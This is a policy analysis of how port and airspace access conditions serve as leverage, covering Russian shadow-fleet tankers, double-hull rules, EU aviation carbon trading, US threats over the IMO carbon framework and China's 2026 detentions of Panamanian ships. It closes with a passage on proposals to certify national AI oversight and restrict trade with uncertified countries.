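Sanctions and safety inspections both restrict access to ports, but they have different purposes. The oil sanctions are meant to reduce Russia's income. A tanker in perfect condition can be on a sanctions list, and repairing a defective one will not get it off the list. When inspectors detain a ship for safety reasons, the owner can get it released by fixing the faults.

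A sanctions listing therefore gives an owner no reason to maintain the ship, and may make the ship more dangerous. The ship can lose access to reputable insurers, classification societies and repair yards. It also stops visiting the ports where strict inspectors might have found its faults. Governments may reasonably accept this risk to put pressure on Russia, but they should not assume that every listing improves safety.

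The results for sanctions and for safety also need separate measures. Russia's income from fossil fuel exports in October 2026 was the highest since December 2022, while export volumes hardly changed from the month before. That is discouraging for the sanctions, although oil prices explain much of it. Export income doesn't measure the condition of the tankers. Fewer false flags improve safety if the ships now have a government that supervises them and insurance that would pay after an accident.

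A ship's valid registration may give nearby countries little protection after an accident. In March 2026 the *Arctic Metagaz*, a Russian-flagged ship carrying 60,000 tonnes of liquefied natural gas, suffered an explosion in the Mediterranean and drifted for more than a month. According to CREA, Russia made no attempt at salvage and left Libya, Malta and Italy to deal with the ship. The explosion alone does not prove that the ship was poorly maintained.

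Port inspection records are not enough to judge how safe the Russian-flagged tankers are. Paris MoU inspectors detained Russian ships five times in 83 inspections from 2023 to 2025, which put Russia on the grey list, with a much better record than the worst flags. But the inspections covered only ships that called at members' ports, and most took place before the recent surge in ships switching to the Russian flag.

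### When owners have another market

Access conditions influence only operators that need the access. Suppose a tanker could earn $3 million a year by trading with strict ports and $1 million elsewhere. Its owner would spend up to $2 million a year to meet the strict ports' rules. If trading elsewhere paid $2.8 million, the owner would spend no more than $200,000, and if it paid over $3 million, the owner would have no commercial reason to comply. Access conditions would likewise not influence AI developers that need no foreign market.

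China and India provide that other market for Russian oil. In October 2026, China received 30% of the oil that shadow tankers carried and India 15%, according to KSE Institute, while the destination of another 47% was unknown. Neither government has joined the Western sanctions, but both inspect foreign ships for safety, China as a member of the Tokyo agreement and India as a member of the Indian Ocean one. Tankers that deliver to either country are therefore still subject to safety rules, at least on paper, though inspectors may apply them less strictly when their country wants the oil.

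A tanker can avoid even these inspections by transferring its cargo to another ship at sea instead of entering the buyer's port. In September 2026, 33 Russian cargoes, about 8% of the country's seaborne oil exports by volume, changed ships at sea at least once, according to FleetLeaks.

The need for access also helps explain why some registries gave way to Western pressure. Panama earns fees from thousands of ships that trade with Europe and America, and their owners would switch registries if its flag caused them problems there. Russia has far less of that business to lose, and it needs the tankers to sell its oil.

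## Access conditions stricter than the international rules

A government with a large market can demand more of foreign ships and aircraft than the international rules require. The United States did so for oil tankers in 1990, and the IMO tightened its own rules within two years. The European Union did so for airlines' carbon emissions in 2012, but exempted long-haul flights before the year ended. By contrast, in 2025 the United States threatened to restrict access to its ports to stop other countries from adopting a common rule.

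### Double hulls for oil tankers

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 37,000 tonnes of crude oil. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Section 4115, reprinted in the National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998), requires tankers in US waters to have a double hull, which no international rule required at the time. A double hull has a second steel skin inside the first, with a space between them, so a rock that tears the outer hull may not reach the oil.

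Any tanker ordered from 30 June 1990 onwards had to have a double hull. Existing ships could keep operating until they reached an age limit, which depended on their size and fell over time. For ships of 30,000 gross tons or more, the limit fell to 23 years, or 28 for those with a double bottom or double sides, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the law. Whatever their age, single-hulled ships had to leave the trade by 2010, and those with only a double bottom or double sides by 2015. Until 2015, single-hulled tankers could still unload at a deepwater port or in designated zones more than 60 miles offshore, which limited the disruption to oil imports.

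Foreign critics objected that the United States had acted unilaterally, as Marine Link recalled in 2000. But in 1992 the IMO adopted a similar rule for tankers of 5,000 deadweight tonnes or more ordered after 6 July 1993. It also began phasing out existing single-hulled tankers, which could sail until they were 30 years old at most. IMO's *Construction Requirements for Oil Tankers* explains that shipyards could not have converted them all at once without severely disrupting trade.

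The United States did not accept the IMO's version, which also allowed a "mid-deck" design. The Americans opposed that design because nobody had yet built such a tanker. Maritime Reporter (1992) noted that the American timetable applied sooner to larger, newer ships, while the IMO's applied sooner to smaller, older ones, including about 40 American tankers. The United States reserved its position on the 1992 amendments, and did so again when the IMO tightened them in 2001.

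For a new ship these differences hardly mattered, because a double hull satisfied both sets of rules. The United States was the world's largest oil importer, and a tanker ordered without a double hull would have been shut out of most US ports from delivery and would have been harder to sell. According to the National Academies, the Act and the IMO amendments had made double hulls the industry standard by 1998.

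After the single-hulled tanker *Erika* broke up off Brittany in December 1999, the European Union pushed the IMO for an earlier phase-out. The tanker owners' association Intertanko supported a revised plan that brought the European proposal into line with the American Act, according to MarineLink's *Accelerated phase-out of single hull tankers and CAS* (2001). In April 2001 the IMO agreed to phase out older tankers between 2003 and 2015. Flag states could let some newer single-hulled ships continue until they were 25 years old, but the international rule explicitly allowed any port state to refuse them entry if it told the IMO, according to treaty notes from the University of Oregon.

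In November 2002 the *Prestige* sank off Spain with 77,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil on board, and Spain and France acted unilaterally against single-hulled tankers. This time, worries about unilateral rules also came from the United States, where the Senate Commerce Committee heard concerns about the effect on oil transport if the EU and the IMO followed. The EU did so in October 2003, when it barred single-hulled tankers carrying heavy fuel oil from its ports and brought its general deadline for phasing them out forward to 2010. The IMO adopted the 2010 deadline that December, as FreightWaves' *IMO ban of old single hull tankers implemented* reported, although flag states could still grant some extensions.

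### Carbon trading for foreign airlines

Under the EU's emissions trading system, a company must hand over one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide it emits. From 1 January 2012 the EU applied this rule to all airlines using its airports, including foreign airlines. An airline flying from San Francisco to London needed allowances for the whole flight, even though most of it was over North America and the Atlantic. Airlines received most of their allowances free. Those that handed over too few faced a fine of €100 for each tonne not covered, and persistent offenders risked an operating ban throughout the EU.

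The American airlines' trade association and three of its members challenged the scheme in the English courts, which referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice. On 21 December 2011 the court upheld the scheme. It held that the Chicago Convention did not bind the EU, because only the member states had joined it. It also found that the scheme did not breach other countries' sovereignty, because it covered only aircraft that chose to land at or take off from an EU airport, where the EU had full jurisdiction. The court said the EU could take into account what an aircraft had emitted elsewhere when setting the terms for using its airports. It also held that the scheme was not a tax on fuel, because the cost to an airline depended on the market price of allowances and on how many it had received free.

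The cost was small at first. Allowances sold for around €7 in 2012, and a return flight across the Atlantic emits roughly a tonne of carbon dioxide per passenger. Even an airline that had to buy every allowance would have paid about €7 per passenger.

The opposition was mostly about who had the right to charge for emissions outside Europe. In February 2012 China forbade its airlines to take part without government permission. India also told its airlines not to cooperate. That month more than 20 countries, including the United States, China, India and Russia, met in Moscow and drew up a list of possible countermeasures, such as charges on European airlines and a halt to talks on new routes. Airbus complained that China was holding up billions of dollars' worth of orders for its aircraft.

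The US Congress passed a law allowing the Transportation Secretary to prohibit American airlines from complying with the EU scheme if this was in the public interest. An airline given such an order would have had to break American law, break European law, or stop flying to Europe. The president signed the law on 27 November 2012, but the Secretary never had to use it. Two weeks before the signing, the European Commission had proposed suspending the scheme for flights to and from countries outside Europe, which it described as a chance for ICAO to agree on a global measure.

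The suspension was meant to last a year, but the EU renewed it several times, so the scheme covers mainly flights within Europe, including those by foreign airlines. In 2016 ICAO adopted a global scheme under which airlines offset emissions above a baseline by paying for reductions elsewhere. Until 2027, countries could choose whether to take part. The European threat probably hastened this agreement, but ICAO's scheme is much weaker than the EU's, which requires allowances for all the emissions it covers. In 2023 the EU kept open the option of covering departing long-haul flights from 2027 if ICAO's scheme proved inadequate.

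### The threats of October 2025

The IMO's proposed Net-Zero Framework would put a price on greenhouse gas emissions from large ships. It would set two clean-fuel standards that rise every year (Zaritsky and Patrick, 2026, *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?*). A ship that missed the higher standard would pay a fee on its shortfall into a fund run by the IMO, and one that also missed the lower standard would pay more. Ships that beat both would earn credits they could sell. The fund would reward the cleanest ships and help poorer countries with the costs.

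In April 2025 the American delegation left the talks and warned of "reciprocal measures", but 63 delegations approved the draft. Just before the adoption meeting that October, the US government listed the penalties it was considering against countries that supported the framework. They included port fees, restrictions on port access, visa restrictions and sanctions, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *Net Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year* (2025).

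On 17 October 2025 the meeting voted 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, to accept a Saudi proposal to adjourn for a year (Argus, *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing*, 2025). S&P Global reported that China, India and Panama, which had supported the framework in April, voted for the delay, and that Japan, Greece and Cyprus abstained.

The threats probably changed some votes. Panama and Greece both depend heavily on shipping and had much to lose from American port restrictions. But the vote alone cannot show how many countries gave way to pressure, because some governments had their own doubts about the cost. Voting for a delay also did not mean rejecting the framework. China voted for the delay but still supported the framework in late 2026.

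Adopting the framework requires a two-thirds majority, but it would still not take effect if countries with half the world's merchant tonnage objected. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register close to half of that tonnage. Pressure on a few flag states can therefore stop a rule that most governments want.

The United States could refuse to accept the framework for itself, but this would not fully protect American ships, because the principle of "no more favourable treatment" would require ports in participating countries to apply the framework to them. The United States could keep the whole trade out of the framework only by stopping its adoption.

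### The talks of 2026

Negotiations resumed in London from 27 April to 1 May 2026, when nearly 100 delegations spoke on the framework. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said members were "back on track" but had to rebuild trust (IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus* (2026)). *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the framework remained largely intact after the next round, despite an American push to weaken it.

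The United States continued to oppose the framework. In November, Laura DiBella, chair of the US Federal Maritime Commission, estimated that it would cost shipping $53 billion to $265 billion a year, according to Ship & Bunker's *US Says IMO Net-Zero Framework "Cannot Be Adopted, Will Never Be Enforced"* (2026). Zaritsky and Patrick estimated that it would cost Americans about $15 each per year by 2030. DiBella's estimate works out at roughly $6 to $32 a year for each person in the world, so the two are closer than they appear. Zaritsky and Patrick argued that the main American objection was to a tax that the US Treasury would neither collect nor spend.

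By late November the United States was reportedly willing to accept rules starting in 2029, provided they included no carbon tax or IMO fund. It said it did not want to use the countermeasures of October 2025, but that they remained available (Ship & Bunker's *US Open to 2029 Start for IMO Emissions Deal* (2026)). During the decisive meeting, which ended on 4 December, DiBella told the Financial Times that she had warned major flag states of consequences worth "billions of dollars", according to MarineLink's *US Threatens Shipping Sanctions Over Global Carbon Tax Proposal* (2026).

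Governments had some reason to believe her. In October her commission had proposed a $200,000 fee on Spanish-flagged ships entering American ports, along with restrictions on Spanish imports (Schuler (2026), in *U.S. Shipping Regulator Proposes $200,000 Fees on Spanish Ships Over Port Ban*). That dispute was about Spain's refusal to admit certain ships to its ports, not carbon rules, but it showed that the United States was willing to follow threats with formal proposals.

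The December meeting did not vote on the framework. Dominguez said that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could make the rules harder to put into practice later (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). Members instead agreed on a three-page outline as the basis for a new legal text. The outline would start with one emissions target, which would split into two at an unspecified date. Shipping companies could also meet their obligations by investing in clean shipping projects, possibly at a profit. Carbon Brief judged the outline weaker than the 2025 framework (2026, *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations*).

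Members still have to agree on the new rules, which would enter into force in 2029 and require ships to comply from 2030. They will meet again on 8 April 2027, and the adjourned adoption session could resume that October, according to The Shipping Tribune's *IMO moves towards convergence on new rules to cut ship emissions*. The talks continue, but the threats have so far delayed the carbon price by at least two years and helped to weaken the proposal.

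The EU has its own carbon price for ships. Since 2024 shipping companies have had to account for all their emissions on voyages between EU ports and half of those on voyages between an EU port and a port elsewhere. If a company fails to hand over its allowances for two or more years, its ships can be banned from EU ports. One reason shipowners want a global agreement is that the EU might then change this scheme. Gao reported that the International Chamber of Shipping wants IMO measures to replace regional charges, so that its members do not pay twice for the same emissions.

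### ICAO's dispute procedure

A government that objects to another country's conditions for foreign aircraft can take the matter to ICAO's Council under Article 84 of the Chicago Convention, but only after trying to negotiate. The Council decides the case, and governments involved in the dispute cannot vote. The losing side can appeal to an arbitral tribunal or the International Court of Justice. An airline that defies a final ruling can be excluded from other members' airspace, and a state that defies one can lose its voting rights.

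Opponents of the EU's carbon scheme considered using this procedure but never did. They could have brought a case against the member states, which the convention binds, though it does not bind the EU. Article 15 forbids charges imposed solely for the right to enter, leave or cross a country's territory, and Article 24 exempts fuel already on board from customs duties. It was unclear whether either rule covered carbon allowances. A complaint of discrimination would have been harder to win, because the scheme's rules were the same for European airlines.

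The United States did file a complaint in an earlier dispute over aircraft noise. In 1999 the EU adopted a regulation restricting older aircraft fitted with "hushkits", devices that quieten their engines enough to meet ICAO's noise standard. American companies made most hushkits, and American airlines owned many of the aircraft. The United States filed its complaint in 2000 against all 15 member states. In 2002 the EU repealed the regulation and let airports decide individually on noise restrictions. The two sides settled without a ruling.

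The procedure is slow, and the Council consists of 36 governments, not independent judges. It first ruled on the merits of a dispute in May 2025, when it upheld claims by Australia and the Netherlands against Russia over the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 almost 11 years earlier. A complaint is therefore more useful for putting pressure on the other side in negotiations than for getting a quick decision.

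### What world trade law allows

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules apply mainly to goods and services, but leave large gaps for transport. The services agreement excludes air traffic rights, and WTO members never finished their negotiations on shipping services. A port restriction can still break trade rules if it affects the goods on board.

Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a country may not treat one member's goods worse than another's, favour its own products over similar imports, or restrict imports other than by duties, taxes or other charges. A measure that breaks these rules can still be lawful under Article XX if it serves one of the purposes listed there, such as protecting human, animal or plant life or conserving exhaustible natural resources. The country must also apply the measure without arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination and must not use it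 as disguised protection for its own industry.

In the *US–Shrimp* case of 1998, the WTO's Appellate Body applied these tests to a ban that covered whole countries. The United States had banned shrimp from any country that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. The Appellate Body accepted the ban's purpose, even though the fishing took place abroad, but found that the United States had applied the ban unfairly. In practice, the United States had required other countries to adopt the same programme as its own, negotiated seriously with only some of them, and given applicants no proper chance to respond before it refused them. The United States then agreed to accept programmes as effective as its own, and the Appellate Body upheld the revised system in 2001.

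A separate agreement covers technical requirements for products. Governments should base these requirements on international standards, but can go further if a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. The requirements must not restrict trade more than necessary. A country that demands more than the international standard therefore has to be ready to explain why the standard is not enough.

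The American threats would be hard to defend under Article XX, because they would penalise a country's cargo for its government's vote at the IMO, which has little to do with the goods or how they were made. The United States would more likely invoke the national security exception, which it says each country can interpret for itself. A WTO panel rejected that reading in 2019 in a case between Ukraine and Russia. But even if a country challenged the penalties and won before a panel, the United States could block the ruling by appealing, because the Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019.

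### Why some conditions held and others did not

A large market was necessary in all these cases, but it was not sufficient. The EU market was important enough in 2012 that no major international airline wanted to leave it, yet the EU still backed down.

| Rule | Harm it addressed | Main opponents' means of retaliation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US double hulls, 1990 | Oil spills on the American coast | Few | The IMO adopted a similar rule |
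| EU hushkit limits, 1999 | Noise around European airports | A complaint at ICAO and trade pressure | The EU repealed the rule |
| EU carbon trading for airlines, 2012 | Global warming | Aircraft orders, route rights and laws against compliance | The EU exempted long-haul flights |
| IMO carbon price, 2025 | Global warming | Port restrictions, fees and sanctions | Members delayed and weakened the proposal |

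Cost to foreign operators is not a good explanation either. A double hull added millions of dollars to the price of a large tanker, while the airline scheme would have added a few euros to a ticket. But American shipowners also had to buy double hulls, and any owner who bought one got a ship that could trade anywhere. Carbon payments produced no such asset, and opponents believed they gave Europe, or later the IMO, a power to tax that belonged to national governments.

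A stricter rule is easier to defend if it prevents harm in the country that imposes it. Few governments could deny that the United States had a right to protect its coast from tankers on their way to its ports. The EU had a weaker claim to regulate what an American aircraft emitted over California. However, the EU also withdrew its aircraft noise rule, even though noise at European airports was clearly a local problem.

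The outcomes of all four cases are consistent with the opponents' capacity to retaliate. Many of the tankers sailed under the flags of Liberia and Panama, which had no market that the United States feared losing. The EU's opponents in 2012 included China, which could buy Boeing aircraft instead of Airbus. In 2025 the opponent was the country with the most valuable ports. Four cases cannot prove a general rule. The EU's carbon price for ships has so far survived, even though it addresses a global harm and covers part of the emissions on voyages outside Europe. It is less demanding than the airline scheme was, since it counts only half the emissions on international voyages, and the strongest opponents of carbon pricing have so far concentrated on the IMO.

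## Ship inspection as political pressure: China and Panama in 2026

On 30 January 2026, Panama's Supreme Court annulled the concession under which CK Hutchison, a Hong Kong conglomerate, ran container terminals at both ends of the Panama Canal. Five weeks later, Chinese ports began detaining far more Panamanian ships than usual. Panama and the United States called this retaliation, while China said it was responding to a series of accidents. Any port may inspect a foreign ship and detain it for serious faults, so it is hard to prove that a government has misused this power.

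### From the court ruling to the July talks

CK Hutchison's 1997 concession covered the ports of Balboa, on the Pacific, and Cristóbal, on the Atlantic. The court ruled after an audit found alleged irregularities. Panama then put terminal companies owned by the shipping groups Maersk and MSC in charge of the ports for 18 months, and CK Hutchison claimed more than $2 billion in damages. The Chinese government called the ruling an "act of bad faith", according to MarineLink's *Concerns Raised by Repeated Chinese Detentions of Panama-Flagged Vessels*. China also summoned Maersk and MSC to Beijing, and its state-owned shipping line COSCO stopped serving Balboa in early March.

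Chinese inspectors stepped up their checks on 8 March. By 12 March they had detained 28 Panama-flagged ships, about three-quarters of all the ships they detained in those five days, according to Lloyd's List's *Panama-flag detentions at Chinese ports spike amid Hutchison port fallout*.

The shares in the table below come from *Gobierno logra máxima reducción en detención de barcos en puertos de China* (Edgardo Dominguez, 2026), a statement by Panama's foreign ministry based on Tokyo MOU data. The ministry also gave the May and July counts. The March count comes from a Lloyd's List article that Kuehne+Nagel reprinted as *No mass exodus from Panama registry yet despite China’s inspection storm*. The April count comes from the security firm Ambrey, as reported in Kuehne+Nagel's *China ramps up detentions of Panama-flag ships, hitting 136 in April*. Dividing each count by its share gives a rough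 number of inspections.

| Month in 2026 | Panamanian ships detained in Chinese ports | Share of inspections ending in detention | Implied inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 92 | 21% | about 440 |
| April | 136 | 35% | about 390 |
| May | 140 | 37% | about 380 |
| June | – | 25% | – |
| July (to about the 23rd) | 16 | 10% | about 160 |

According to Ambrey, Chinese ports typically detained between 13 and 32 Panamanian ships a month from January 2025 to February 2026. The monthly average for 2025 was about 20. The July count covers only part of the month, but at the same pace the full month would have had about 22 detentions, so the number was back to normal.

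The earlier share is harder to establish. Lloyd's List Intelligence found that inspections of Panamanian ships doubled in March, according to The Maritime Executive's *China Denies Targeting Panama-Flagged Ships for Increased Inspections*. That implies about 220 inspections in a normal month, and 20 detentions in 220 inspections is about 9%, close to the July share. This estimate is rough because Lloyd's List Intelligence also found that inspections nearly doubled again in April, which does not fit the ministry's figures.

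If the estimate is about right, inspections in May were less than twice the normal level, but the share ending in detention had roughly quadrupled. Boarding more ships normally lowers the share detained. Inspectors had probably started detaining ships for faults they would previously have told the crew to fix, since Panama's ships are unlikely to have become four times worse within weeks.

### Punishment or a safety campaign

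In late March DiBella, the Federal Maritime Commission's chair, accused China of detaining Panamanian ships "under the guise of port state control". She said in *Statement of Chairman DiBella on China's Detention of Panama-Flagged Vessels* that the inspections followed informal directives and appeared intended to punish Panama. The statement gave her own views, not the Commission's, and included no evidence of the directives.

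The one report of a directive is weak evidence. According to Kuehne+Nagel's *Panama-flag detentions at Chinese ports spike amid Hutchison port fallout*, Trump administration officials told Breitbart News about an email from a shipping line to Panama's consulate in Greece. The email reportedly said that China's maritime safety agency had warned of detentions "due to political reasons". The account is third-hand and comes from a government that had taken Panama's side.

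China defends the inspections by pointing to accidents involving Panamanian ships. Global Times' *China's port state control inspections on Panama-flagged vessels* (2026) quotes Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesperson, who said in July that Panamanian ships had made up less than 20% of foreign arrivals since January but had caused around 50% of accidents and of the resulting deaths and disappearances. Chinese officials cited collisions with fishing boats in particular.

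If these figures are right, a Panamanian ship was at least four times as likely as another foreign ship to have an accident on a given visit. That would be a good reason to inspect Panama's ships more often. But Lin did not say how many accidents there were. If Panamanian ships caused three out of six, their share would be 50%. A share at least that high would occur by chance about one time in ten even if Panamanian ships were no more dangerous than others.

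The faults that inspectors recorded would be better evidence. A campaign prompted by collisions should have found many problems with radar, lookouts and crew fatigue. If inspectors mostly detained ships over faulty fire doors and paperwork, China's explanation would be less convincing.

Some of the ships did have poor records. Tokyo MOU's *Under performing ships for March 2026* (2026) lists the Panamanian gas carrier *Myra Gas* with five detentions, including one in the Chinese port of Shantou on 13 February, before the campaign began. Panamanian ships' detention rate in the Paris MOU region is also above average, but it barely rose in 2025, so European inspectors had not seen a sudden decline in the ships' condition.

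The treatment of other flags is the strongest evidence against China's account. *Panama-Flagged Ships Dominate China Detentions in Sudden March Spike* (van Marle, 2026) reports that Chinese ports detained 91 Panamanian ships in March and 32 ships of all other flags combined. If Panamanian ships made up 20% of arrivals that month, they were about 11 times as likely as other ships to be detained on each visit. The accident figures would suggest a much smaller difference, since ships of other flags were involved in about half of the accidents. Yet Ambrey found no similar rise in detentions for those ships.

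The timing also points to retaliation, though less clearly. The surge followed the ruling and coincided with COSCO's withdrawal from Balboa. In June Xie Feng, China's ambassador to the United States, denied that China was targeting any flag, but in the same speech urged Panama to "correct its mistakes" over the concession. Detentions then fell as the two governments negotiated.

But the timing of the fall does not exactly match that of the talks. The two foreign ministers met in New York in late May, and La Prensa's *El aumento de la retención de buques en China acelera el éxodo* (2026) reported two weeks later that the detentions were continuing. A Panamanian delegation was due in China from 16 to 18 July, according to Newsroom Panama's *To Address the Detention of Panamanian Flagged Ships* (2026), but July's low figures mostly cover days before that meeting. A safety campaign could also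 have wound down in the summer because inspectors had already dealt with the worst ships.

The evidence suggests that a ship's flag mattered much more than its condition. It does not show who gave the order, or that inspectors invented any faults.

### Ships leaving Panama's register

Most of the immediate harm fell on shipowners with no connection to the canal terminals. In March, 39% of the detained ships belonged to Japanese owners, according to Lloyd's List's *Panama-flag vessel detentions at Chinese ports could hit 100 in March*. These owners could not reverse the court's ruling, but they could deprive Panama of their fees by moving their ships to another flag.

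Few ships left Panama's register at first. Lloyd's List counted 36 large cargo ships that left between 9 March and 8 April, out of about 5,000 on the register. Seven moved to the Marshall Islands' register and six to Liberia's. A US congressional advisory body found that more than 80 ships left in April and another 150 in May because of the inspections, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Committee Urges Sanctions Over China’s Detention of Panama-Flagged Ships* (2026).

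Panama's government attributed the shrinking of the register to a policy of putting the quality of ships before their number, Jiménez (2026) reported in October in *Las detenciones en puertos chinos golpean al registro de naves panameño*. Maritime specialists blamed the detentions, and the deputy foreign minister, Carlos Hoyos, admitted that they had played a part.

Both explanations are probably partly right, but the quality policy explains the earlier departures better than the later ones. Panama had been removing shadow-fleet ships under Western pressure, and departures rose in the second half of 2025 as a result. Departures then fell from November and picked up again only in the second half of March. That is about when owners reacting to the detentions would have started to leave, since changing flag usually takes one to four weeks.

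Some owners may have wanted to leave Panama's registry but had no good alternative. A source at another open registry told Lloyd's List that many of the ships were too old for the mainstream flags. Smaller registries might accept them but would risk their own ratings, because a few detentions can ruin a small fleet's record.

### The IMO Council and the call for sanctions

Foreign governments could put little direct pressure on Chinese port officials. In April the United States and five Latin American and Caribbean countries issued a joint statement supporting Panama (Schuler 2026, *US-Led Bloc Condemns China Pressure on Panama-Flagged Ships*). In July the American and Panamanian delegates raised the matter at the IMO Council and asked for stronger protection against political interference in shipping.

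The American ambassador, Warren Stephens, told the IMO that it could not ignore China's behaviour, according to The Maritime Executive's *China Again Refutes US Claims of Maritime Coercion Against Panama* (2026). Panama's president, José Raúl Mulino, had already said there was "no technical or safety justification" for the rise in detentions. China replied with Lin's accident figures. The IMO can host such an argument but has no power to order a port to release a ship.

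DiBella spoke out again in July, saying in a Federal Maritime Commission statement that the inspections had continued "with no sign of abatement", although the share ending in detention had already fallen from 37% in May to 25% in June. She warned that treating the detentions as normal would set a bad precedent.

The strongest proposal came on 18 November in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), which called the detentions "economic coercion". According to International Business Times' *China Detained Nearly 500 Panama-Flagged Ships* (2026), the commission asked Congress to let the president respond with economic measures, including sanctions under existing powers. It also recommended referring the dispute to the IMO and having the Federal Maritime Commission investigate and report within 90 days. The commission can only advise Congress.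 Its recommendations came four months after detentions had returned to normal levels, so sanctions would serve mainly to deter China from repeating the campaign.

The Federal Maritime Commission can already charge foreign carriers substantial fees, limit the cargo they may carry and restrict their access to American ports (Marvin, 2026, *Lucy Marvin's Maritime Musings*). If it used these powers against Chinese shipping lines, both countries would be using port access to settle a dispute about canal terminals. The American case is also weaker because Washington had itself threatened port restrictions over the IMO's carbon rules.

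### Disputed detentions in a shared record

The detentions may affect Panama's rating in Asia for years. The Tokyo MOU, to which China belongs, grades flags on three years of inspections, so detentions from 2026 will count in three successive lists. Chinese ports detained nearly 500 Panamanian ships during the campaign, roughly 400 more than the 100 or so that would have been normal over the same months.

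For a flag with 20,000 inspections and 1,000 detentions over three years, 400 more detentions would raise its detention rate from 5% to 7%. Under the formula both regions use, that would move the flag from the best list to the middle one, even if its ships were no worse. Panama's actual result will depend on its inspections and detentions across the whole region. Jiménez (2026) reported in *Clasificación en Tokio MOU depende de varios factores* that industry experts did not expect detentions in one area alone to decide the rating.

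Panama cannot repair its record by losing the detained ships, because a detention stays on the record of the flag the ship had at the time. It also stays on the records of the ship and its company, so an owner whose sound ship was held in Shanghai may face more inspections in Australia or Japan. Inspectors there would then have less time for dangerous ships.

Inspectors elsewhere could disregard Chinese detentions of Panamanian ships, but some of those ships really were unsafe, and a list of detentions doesn't show which ones. A shared record saves work only if each authority can trust the others' entries.

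### Safeguards against political detention

The Tokyo Memorandum commits its members to inspect foreign ships without discriminating by flag. This gives Panama a better argument than the right of innocent passage, which Mulino invoked in June, according to Global Times' *Chinese actions involving Panama-flagged vessels fully comply with intl conventions* (2026). That right protects ships passing a coast, not ships in port. The Memorandum, however, is an agreement between maritime authorities, and no court enforces it.

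Other safeguards apply to individual ships. As in the Paris region, inspectors must give reasons for detaining a ship, and its owner can appeal or claim compensation for undue delay.

A flag state or recognised organisation can also ask the port authority to reconsider a detention. If it is still dissatisfied, it can ask for a review panel drawn from other member authorities. The panel examines the documents and gives an opinion on whether the detention was justified. The opinion is not binding, and the port authority can even refuse to correct the record.

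It is unclear whether owners or Panama's registry used any of these procedures in 2026. Publicly, Panama mostly pursued diplomacy. By 23 July the two governments had agreed to revise their maritime transport agreement, which gives Panamanian ships advantages in Chinese ports. In October the shipping industry was still pressing them to complete the renewal. Until the renewal is complete, Panama has a reason to avoid antagonising China with hundreds of formal complaints.

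Appeals and review panels would be poorly suited to this kind of dispute anyway, because each case considers only whether one ship's faults justified detaining it. An inspector who boards a ship because of its flag may still find a lifeboat that does not launch, and a panel would rightly uphold a detention on that ground. Detecting the discrimination requires comparing many inspections to see whether inspectors treat similar faults more leniently on ships of other flags.

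The Tokyo authorities hold the records, so they could make that comparison themselves. They could recalculate each flag's rating leaving out one member's detentions at a time, and investigate if the rating changed sharply. This would limit how much one government could damage another's rating, though it would not free a detained ship. The members, including China, would have to agree to the change.

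## The proposal to certify countries' AI oversight and restrict trade with the rest

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a version of the port and airspace conditions for AI. A new body, the International AI Organization (IAIO), would judge whether each country oversees its AI industry properly. Countries that passed would refuse to import AI, or goods made with it, from countries that failed. They could also refuse to sell those countries the specialised chips that developers use to train advanced models.

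The plan covers only civilian AI, meaning everything except systems that states build for sensitive purposes such as war or intelligence. Private companies do most of the leading research, and the researchers who proposed the plan expected agreement on military AI to take much longer.

### Certifying governments, not companies

The IAIO would set minimum standards together with national regulators and the industry. It would then check whether each country had put the standards into law and could reliably enforce them. In the version that the researchers sketched, a government would have to license:

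- the development and use of any model whose training takes more than about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The developer would tell the regulator beforehand about the data, training procedure and hardware, and the developer or a third party would assess the risks to society.
- companies that use more than a certain amount of computing power for training. They would have to show that their systems were secure and that they had followed earlier rules.
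- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. They would have to account for their chips, turn away unlicensed developers and report customers who were training frontier models, the most capable kind.

Licensing data centres would help regulators enforce the other licences, because a developer that never applied for a licence might still appear in a data centre's reports. The numbers were only examples, and the researchers expected the training threshold to change as better algorithms let developers achieve more with the same computing power.

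A small country might not be able to employ enough specialists to do all this. The IAIO could monitor companies on its behalf, though the country would still impose any penalties. Flag states similarly delegate ship surveys to classification societies, but shipowners usually pay the surveyors, which creates a conflict of interest. An IAIO funded by fees from AI companies could have the same problem.

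Trager, Kreps and Harack suggested in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players could start the scheme and draw in others through their trade policies. The founders would not need a treaty, since each country would enforce the scheme through its own laws.

### Making members enforce the rules

Trade restrictions hurt the country that imposes them, because its businesses lose a supplier or a customer. Each member would therefore prefer the others to impose them, and if enough members held back, an uncertified country would lose little trade.

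*International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) distinguished two ways to deal with this free-riding. Under "basic" enforcement, each country decides for itself whether to restrict trade with uncertified countries. Under "strong" enforcement, a country must write the restrictions into its own law to be certified. A member that stopped restricting trade would lose its certificate, and with it access to the other members' markets. Enforcement normally requires members to act together, but under this rule they would have to act together to avoid it.

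This arrangement is clever, but it mostly shifts the free-riding problem to enforcement. Someone still has to withdraw the certificate of a member that keeps the law on its books but ignores it. If that member is a large market, all the others would lose by cutting it off, so they might prefer to overlook the violation.

The researchers warned that the strong version would take more political will to launch and might be fragile. If a key state left, the others might stop requiring enforcement, and the scheme would fall back to the basic version "if it survived at all". They thought the departure of a few key markets might be enough to set this off.

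They also noted that similar requirements have worked well in parts of maritime regulation. Under the "no more favourable treatment" clause, for example, ports must apply the conventions to ships from countries that have not joined. But a port can do this by inspecting the ship itself, without stopping trade with the ship's home country.

### What the plan borrows

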